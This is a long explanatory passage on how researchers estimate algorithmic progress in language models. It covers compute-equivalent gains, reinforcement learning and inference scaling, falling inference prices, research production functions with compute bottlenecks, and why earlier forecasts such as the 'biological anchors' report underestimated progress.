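Epoch AI derived that rate from the difference in their MMLU scores by estimating how much more compute would have produced the same improvement. It based the estimate on the relationship between compute and scores among OpenAI's other models that don't reason at length before answering. Over the five years between the models, 2× a year compounds to about 30× and 5× a year to about 3,000×. With training compute growing 5× a year, software would account for 30% to 50% of progress.

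This estimate is biased in both directions. OpenAI's larger models had better methods as well as more compute, so the relationship probably overstates how much compute alone would have improved GPT-3, which makes the software gain look too small. In the other direction, gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, which uses extra compute that the comparison leaves out. It may also have learned from the outputs of stronger models, and only it could have benefited from data chosen to help with MMLU, which appeared a few months after GPT-3. Because the comparison holds only training compute fixed, the estimated gain includes the effects of everything else that changed.

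Nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, allows a comparison that holds performance fixed instead. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on CORE, a collection of tests of reasoning and knowledge. According to Karpathy, training GPT-2 in 2019 took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. Seven years later, training nanochat took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73, roughly 600 times less.

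In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source | Saving | Share of log saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Optimisation for the hardware and set-up | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

These numbers are guesses, and Byrnes says he didn't check them in detail. The hardware figure comes from an average improvement of 30% a year rather than from the chips that OpenAI and Karpathy used. That rate compounds to about 6× over seven years.

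A rough calculation with those chips gives a much larger figure. GPT-2 took 5,376 chip-hours at $8 each, and nanochat took 24 at about $3 each. By their makers' specifications, an H100 can do about eight times as many operations per second as a TPU v3. At peak speed, a dollar therefore bought about 21 times as many operations in the nanochat run. That would leave about 28× of the cost reduction for algorithms, optimisation and data together, whereas Byrnes's figures for them multiply to 100×.

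Patel and Han's experiment comes close to testing two of the other figures, because it started from GPT-2's recipe and a dataset much like GPT-2's. Its scale was also similar to nanochat's. If nanochat's chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, it probably took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only a few times more than the experiment's largest runs. Patel and Han's gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes support Byrnes's guess that data contributed more than learning algorithms did.

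But those two gains multiply to 44×, which is already more than the 28× left after hardware, even before counting any gain from optimisation. So either some of these numbers are wrong or the gains overlap. Nanochat may have used its chips less efficiently than OpenAI did, and Karpathy's estimate of GPT-2's cost may be too low. A more direct test would be to train nanochat on GPT-2's kind of text and measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Byrnes points out that anyone can download nanochat and try.

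## Progress from post-training, reasoning and cheaper inference

Most of the estimates so far use a compute figure that consists almost entirely of pretraining. This worked well enough until recently because, according to Epoch AI, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. It works badly for newer models, most clearly for GPT-5. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the roughly hundredfold growth from each GPT generation to the next. Instead, OpenAI probably used less than it had for GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier.

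Growth accounting gives an absurd answer when applied to GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 would have needed 28 times as much training compute to make up GPT-5's lead of 0.56 units, according to the estimate of compute's effect in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. But GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so compute's contribution is negative, and the residual implies that algorithms and data became more than 28 times as efficient in half a year. Part of that residual came from the compute GPT-5 uses while it answers, which training figures leave out, and part came from a kind of post-training that needed little compute at first.

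### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, developers have trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a program can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a typical version:

1. Give the model 48 mathematics problems and have it write 16 solutions to each.
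2. Check the final answers and give each solution a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Subtract the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward.
4. Adjust the parameters to make solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

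RL therefore combines an algorithm, data and compute. The rule for adjusting the parameters is the algorithm. The data are the problems and the programs that check the model's solutions, and developers need harder problems as models improve. Generating the solutions takes compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's RL training for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and that OpenAI used over ten times more RL compute for o3 than for o1.

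Longer reasoning at inference, when the model answers a question, is mostly extra compute. But a model needs suitable training to use that compute well, so part of the benefit comes from the training.

At first, reinforcement learning (RL) cost very little for what it achieved. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. For a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, an extra $4 million on post-training would help at least as much as an extra $400 million on pretraining. Epoch AI also estimates, very roughly, that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

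OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, the practice tasks and the compute for experiments, all of which matter more with a larger model. GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that more pretraining had stopped helping.

### Earlier post-training techniques

Before reasoning models, researchers had already found similar improvements that needed little extra training compute. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues studied more than a dozen techniques and estimated that most of them improved performance, on the tests that suited them, by as much as training with 5 to 30 times the compute would. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the original training compute.

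| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9× | None | 10× |
| Rating 100 candidate solutions and submitting the best | Over 26× | 0.05% | 200× |

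Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer did better than GPT-3 on several tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more compute to train, so the gain was at least 20×. They have little confidence in the individual figures and didn't estimate the techniques' combined gain.

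The last two rows show why such gains are hard to classify. Rating 100 solutions improves results as much as training with 26 times more compute, but each answer then takes 200 times more compute to produce. For a model with many users, that could add up to far more compute than the larger training run.

### How much reasoning models gained

Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the same measure to reasoning in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate how much training compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided that amount by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's presumed base model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9×. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged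 from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

The true gain could be larger, because newer GPT models also had better methods, the same bias as in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. The gain also varies a lot between tasks. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, but most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, and RL works best on such tasks. Reasoning barely helped with writing fiction or with guessing where someone took a photo.

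Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but o1 came out five months after the estimated change, so the timing is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

To separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning, Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking on and off. They assume that 3.5 Sonnet was the base model for 3.7 Sonnet, and they attribute about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. However, even with extended thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so the half they attribute to training includes some of the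 effect of longer reasoning.

Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, corrected for this with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below it the older model's score fell. That gap is the benefit of training when the answer length stays the same. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers, up to 30 times as long on MATH Level 5.

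| Test | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning (Ord) | Shapley share, if length alone adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 31% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% | 46% |

Ord's shares depend on counting training first, which credits longer reasoning with everything it adds to a model already trained to use it. Counting longer reasoning first would require giving the older model the same long reasoning budget, and the data include no such test. If the older model gained nothing from that budget, then under the Shapley method, longer reasoning would get the shares in the last column. If it gained something, but less than the newer model did, the shares would fall between the two columns. Ord has good evidence that most of the improvement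 required longer answers, which companies must pay for each time they run the model, but much weaker evidence that inference compute deserves most of the credit.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour each) to study what happens when developers increase RL compute. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that this curve fits well:

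R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the fraction of solutions that are correct, and R₀ is its starting value. C is RL compute, A is the ceiling that R approaches, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one of the paper's comparisons, B was about 2 for its best recipe. Tripling compute from the midpoint then takes a model from 50% to 90% of the possible gain, and tripling it again only takes it to 99%. Further progress requires a better method, other problems or a larger model.

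The ceiling also makes compute-equivalent gains hard to interpret. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. No amount of RL compute would bring the old version to 55%, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite. Yet the same change made little difference to this model once the other improvements had been made.

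Pretraining still matters a great deal for RL. In the same study, a larger model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model while using one-sixth as much RL compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size follows a power law in training compute, much as it does in pretraining.

Some of RL's gains may also come from making better use of what a model already learned in pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems. The trained model got more answers right on the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts at each problem it often solved fewer mathematics problems than the original model. This suggests that RL mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

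On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have found these strategies.

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute brings much smaller returns than inference compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

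Companies could increase RL compute rapidly while it was a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggests they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had predicted that RL would soon use so much compute that its growth would slow to the overall rate for training compute, about 4× a year.

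In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence for the 10,000× figure thin. The figure relies on slopes from a few points on OpenAI charts that leave out the amounts of compute. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that RL lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

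Ord wrote in November 2025 that reinforcement learning (RL) might bring another jump or two before cheap gains ran out. The best score on Epoch AI's index was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026, but that doesn't show whether RL compute, longer reasoning, or better methods and data sustained the rise.

### Falling prices at a fixed level of performance

A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, so inference efficiency needs its own estimate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. The calculation has five steps:

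1. Multiply the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged for them.
2. Keep only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.
3. Fit an equation in which the logarithm of the price depends on the score and the date.
4. Repeat this for open models alone. Any company can offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them.
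5. Divide the result by the yearly improvement in hardware.

| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open models, after removing hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Gundlach and colleagues interpret the remaining gain of about 3× a year as algorithmic progress in inference. The 90% intervals run from 1.5× to 6.8× on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4× to 7.9× on the mathematics test. Without the second step, which excludes models that are both worse and more expensive, the estimates drop to 0.85× on GPQA Diamond, which means no progress, and 1.9× on the mathematics test. The exclusion makes sense because buyers have little reason to choose such models, but it means the 3× describes only the best-value models.

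The hardware adjustment is slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume that the cost of computing falls 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5×. The adjustment for competition is less certain. If companies with closed models also found private ways to run them more efficiently, some of the gap between the first two rows is technical progress.

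Byrnes accepts the figure of 3× a year, but proposes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of it comes from distillation, since small models improve along with the large ones they are trained to imitate. This is compatible with *The Price of Progress*, which defines algorithmic progress broadly enough to include distillation. But if Byrnes is right, part of the improvement is due to the compute used to train the large models.

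Byrnes doesn't measure distillation's share. Prices fell much faster at high scores than at low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by 31× a year in the top group and 1.7× in the bottom group. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason, and mixture of experts is another. Epoch AI also mentions more efficient ways of generating tokens and models that reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with only 5 million, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold.

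Byrnes also points out that this figure shouldn't be used to confirm estimates of training efficiency. It is the only one of the three estimates mentioned at the start (3× to 4× a year) that measures inference.

The cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark, however, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of the best-value models' scores rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 at a constant price, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On the mathematics test, the two rates were much closer, at 2.6 overall and 2.2 at a constant price.

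That seems to conflict with Ord's finding that longer reasoning mattered most in mathematics, but Ord compared two models released months apart, while *The Price of Progress* follows many models over a year and a half. Spending more on inference can help a lot at any one time even if cheaper models soon catch up. On the mathematics test, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched the score that a $1.00 model had reached about three months earlier.

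### What companies don't publish

Companies rarely say how much compute they use for post-training. Outsiders also have to guess which base model a reasoning model came from and how much compute went into writing its practice tasks and scoring its answers. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the compute for scoring in its experiments, because a model that judges each step of an argument needs compute too. Epoch AI says in its essay on software progress that there is too little public data to estimate a reliable trend in post-training compute, so existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture post-training.

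This can distort the shares. For example, suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining in each of two years, while its RL compute rises from 1 unit to 100, and the new model improves as much as it would from a 15× increase in effective compute. If researchers count only pretraining, compute hasn't grown, and they attribute all of the progress to algorithms and data. If they count all training compute, it has grown from 101 units to 200, which explains about 25% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If the new model also uses ten times more compute for each answer, some of the remaining 75% comes from inference. Researchers have no standard way to add inference compute, which depends on how much people use the model, to the compute used once for training.

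Leaving out the compute used for post-training and inference makes the share of progress due to algorithms and data look too large. Studies that measure only pretraining loss, or that exclude reasoning models, can instead make that share look too small, because they also miss the gains from better post-training methods and data.

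## Whether research can advance without more compute

Growth accounting treats compute and algorithms as separate contributions, but researchers also use compute to run experiments when they develop algorithms, and the usual compute figures leave those experiments out. If researchers could not have found better methods without them, part of the progress attributed to algorithms should be attributed to compute, and to the companies that paid for it.

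The size of that part depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. They might design experiments more carefully or test more ideas on small models. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test run, hiring more people will only make researchers wait longer for chips.

### A research production function

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with two inputs, research compute (K) and researchers (L):

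rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and F is its total research effort. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of improvement, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. θ is a constant. Research effort combines the two inputs:

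F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ sets the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits progress. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

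The table shows how much a company's research effort grows if it hires more researchers without adding any experiment compute, assuming the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 330× | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41× | 32× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 10× | About 30× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

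Doubling the number of researchers has almost the same effect whether the elasticity is 0.83 or 2.58, so the elasticity is hard to estimate from small changes in staffing. The difference becomes large only when one input grows much more than the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the ceiling of about 30× to illustrate the economic argument that AI systems could not keep accelerating AI research without more compute, however many automated researchers there were.

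### Dividing the credit for better algorithms

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues including Whitfill and Wu, gives a way to estimate how much progress a company gets from its research effort:

return to research = growth in algorithmic efficiency / growth in research effort

Both growth rates are logarithmic. Growth in research effort is the average growth of researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI assistants, weighted by the company's spending on each. Spending is a reasonable weight if companies minimise their costs, because they then spend on each input in proportion to what a 1% increase in it would add to research effort. The formula also requires efficiency to grow at a steady rate.

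Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experiment compute both grow about 3× a year, so research effort also grows 3×. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year too, the return to research effort is ln 3/ln 3 = 1, which means that 1% more effort would bring 1% more efficiency in the long run. This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. The return would be 0.63 if efficiency grew 2× a year and 2.1 if it grew 10×.

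The same weights can divide the credit for better algorithms between compute and researchers. In the earlier example, training compute grew 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so algorithms accounted for 41% of progress. If half of research spending goes to experiment compute, and experiment compute grows as fast as staff, half of that 41% comes from compute, and compute's total share rises from 59% to about 80%. At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute makes up about 70% of combined spending on research compute and staff, excluding final training runs. Using 70% instead of half would raise compute's total share to 88%. Corporate funding also pays for the researchers, so nearly all of the 41% depends on funding of some kind.

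This calculation assumes that research effort is the only source of efficiency growth. Epoch AI's essay on software progress notes that larger training runs may also contribute, because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scales. If larger runs account for half of the growth in the logarithm of efficiency, the return to research is 0.5 rather than 1.

Companies have not published most of the figures needed for a better estimate. Outsiders have little information on training compute since 2024 and almost none on how much companies spend running AI models for research. Staff totals don't separate researchers from other employees. Spending on running models for research may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. Even total research budgets would be hard to interpret,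 because chips get cheaper while researchers don't, and no standard price index covers both.

### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' choices. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using more than 10% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is above 1. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

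When they treated raw compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers and compute are good substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its frontier models, the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

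The answers differ because compute became much cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, while the compute used in a frontier training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment at frontier scale then costs 100 times more relative to a researcher's pay. Companies used far more compute per researcher over the period. If the input is raw compute, they seem to have switched to it because it became cheaper, but if the input is frontier experiments, they seem to have had no choice but to pay the higher price.

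Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments the same every year, whatever they cost. That pushes the second elasticity towards zero, because only changes in staff numbers can show any substitution. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

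The one-third ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, so the true ratio may have been closer to nine to one. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

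The estimate for raw compute has problems too. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. A value below 1 makes the inputs complements, though at 0.89 only weak ones. Whitfill and Wu also note that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, yet the result changed completely. This is some evidence against easy substitution, but the data are very poor.

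Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper test would vary AI assistance instead of staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also consider experiments the best way to improve the evidence.

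### What known innovations cost to develop

Published research gives more direct evidence of how much compute researchers have needed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper.

Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/500,000 of what OpenAI later used to train GPT-4. Nine of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't have to train a model fully to check them. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers developed ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across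 many chips, on a cluster with about the power of 50 H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the innovations took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute used to develop a typical innovation has been rising, however. Excluding innovations that needed almost none, it grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). Frontier training compute grew faster, at 5× a year, so developing a new method now takes less compute relative to using it in the largest models. But compute per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so spending on experiments for each innovation still rose about 1.9× a year.

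These figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests on larger models, so they understate how much compute the research used. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more economically. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may account for more or less than half of the gains. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, most of the gain comes from two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer took little compute to develop, while the Chinchilla correction took a series of training runs that used a lot of it.

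### Whether small experiments predict large ones

An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a frontier model. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, the essay suggests that training GPT-2 on human feedback or long reasoning would probably have been a waste of time, although both became very important for larger models. Researchers could have thought of these methods without much compute, but needed large models to find out how valuable the methods were.

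*Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls an improvement compute-independent if its benefit is the same at every scale, and compute-dependent if its benefit varies with scale. To test the distinction, Jack Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how much each change reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss.

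| Change | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
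| Sparse attention, which looks at fewer earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

As Sanderson and colleagues expected, the two compute-dependent changes made the smaller model less compute-efficient and had little effect on the efficiency of the larger one. A researcher who tested them only on the smaller model might have rejected them. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so the smaller experiment would have overstated their value in the larger model.

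Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and some of the results conflict. In the larger model, both compute-dependent changes reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be above 1, but the reported gains are below 1. Counting steps also leaves out some practical benefits. FlashAttention saved no steps in the larger model, but it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320.

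*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) concludes from the team's research that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate. There is better evidence that validating them takes this much compute than that finding them does. The Transformer is the largest compute-dependent gain in the paper, but its inventors needed very little compute by today's standards. Muon, the optimizer that came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, also took little compute to discover, and developers later used it in much larger models.

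Even companies that learn from the leading AI developers have to pay for some validation experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai as evidence of this.

Researchers need fewer large experiments if they can predict the results from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Better methods of prediction could make research less dependent on compute, but prediction still often fails, as in the examples above.

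### If compute stopped growing

The 41% share for algorithms covers a period in which the number of researchers, experiment compute and training compute all grew together, so it does not show that this part of progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

If the number of researchers kept growing 3× a year, there would be 1,000 times as many after a little over six years. If experiment compute grew at the same rate, research effort would also rise 1,000-fold. If experiment compute stayed fixed, and the two inputs were weighted equally as before, research effort would rise 330-fold at an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, but only tenfold at 0.83. The same shares of past progress are consistent with all of these outcomes.

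Holding training compute fixed as well would slow progress further, because methods whose benefit grows with scale would stop becoming more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

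## Whether forecasters have underestimated incremental research

Several well-known forecasts made between 2020 and 2025 expected much less progress than followed. One explanation is that forecasters underrated incremental research. A 1.2× improvement looks unimportant by itself, but ten of them give a 6.2× improvement (1.2¹⁰) if they multiply fully. Someone who added the ten 20% gains instead would expect only 3×. In practice, gains often don't multiply fully, so the total tends to be below 6.2×.

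Forecasters may have underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers can check this against later measurements. Forecasters may also have predicted benchmark scores that were too low, but they could have made that error by overlooking either larger training runs or research.

### The efficiency assumption in "biological anchors"

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report that used "biological anchors" to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI summarises the framework as one that treats compute as a key bottleneck. The calculation has four steps:

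1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using comparisons with biology. One comparison is the computing capacity of a human brain. Another is all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
2. Lower that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
3. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, from chip prices and willingness to spend.
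4. Find the year in which the affordable compute reaches the requirement.

The median answer was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened next, using a 2025 review by John Crox that relied on Epoch AI's data. The table shows the yearly growth rates. Cotra's figure for compute is inferred from the other two.

| | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
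|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Training compute | 2.8× (inferred) | 3.6× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Over five years, the difference between 3.6× and 10.7× a year compounds to a factor of about 230. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77% of Cotra's error and compute for 23%. If training compute grew 5× a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, algorithms' share falls to 59%. Either way, her largest mistake was about algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate, but she left out the growing length of training runs.

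Cotra warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other component of her report. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet and later image classifiers, which implies a gain of about 1.7× a year. She chose a slower rate for two reasons. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but they can't do that for transformative AI because nobody has built it. Transformative AI might also require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

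That discount explains only about 31% of the gap between 1.3× and 3.0×. The rest comes from the source's own figure of 1.7×, which is well below 3.0× partly because AlexNet's accuracy was so easy to reach.

The comparison is a poor test of the discount because the later figure of 3.0× comes from the kind of measurable task that Cotra thought would exaggerate progress. Nobody yet knows how fast the compute needed for transformative AI has been falling, so her reasoning could still be right. It is much clearer that a single study of image classifiers was a bad guide to progress in language models.

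The later figure may be too low. Epoch AI's essay on software progress reports that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider 3× a year too conservative, and Anson Ho's own best guess is 10×. Some of the measured gain comes from methods that save more compute in larger training runs, so a forecaster who underestimated compute growth would also have underestimated this part of algorithmic progress.

The error had a large effect on the forecast. Davidson's 2023 version of the model, in which AI helps to speed up AI research, gave a median date of 2043. When Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's, the date moved to 2030. Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022. Her original model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the model was overconfident because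 it used single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. Cotra could have allowed for earlier dates by using a range of values, even without knowing the right rate.

### The forecasts for MATH

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a collection of about 12,000 competition problems for middle and high school students. That August the group commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

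The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

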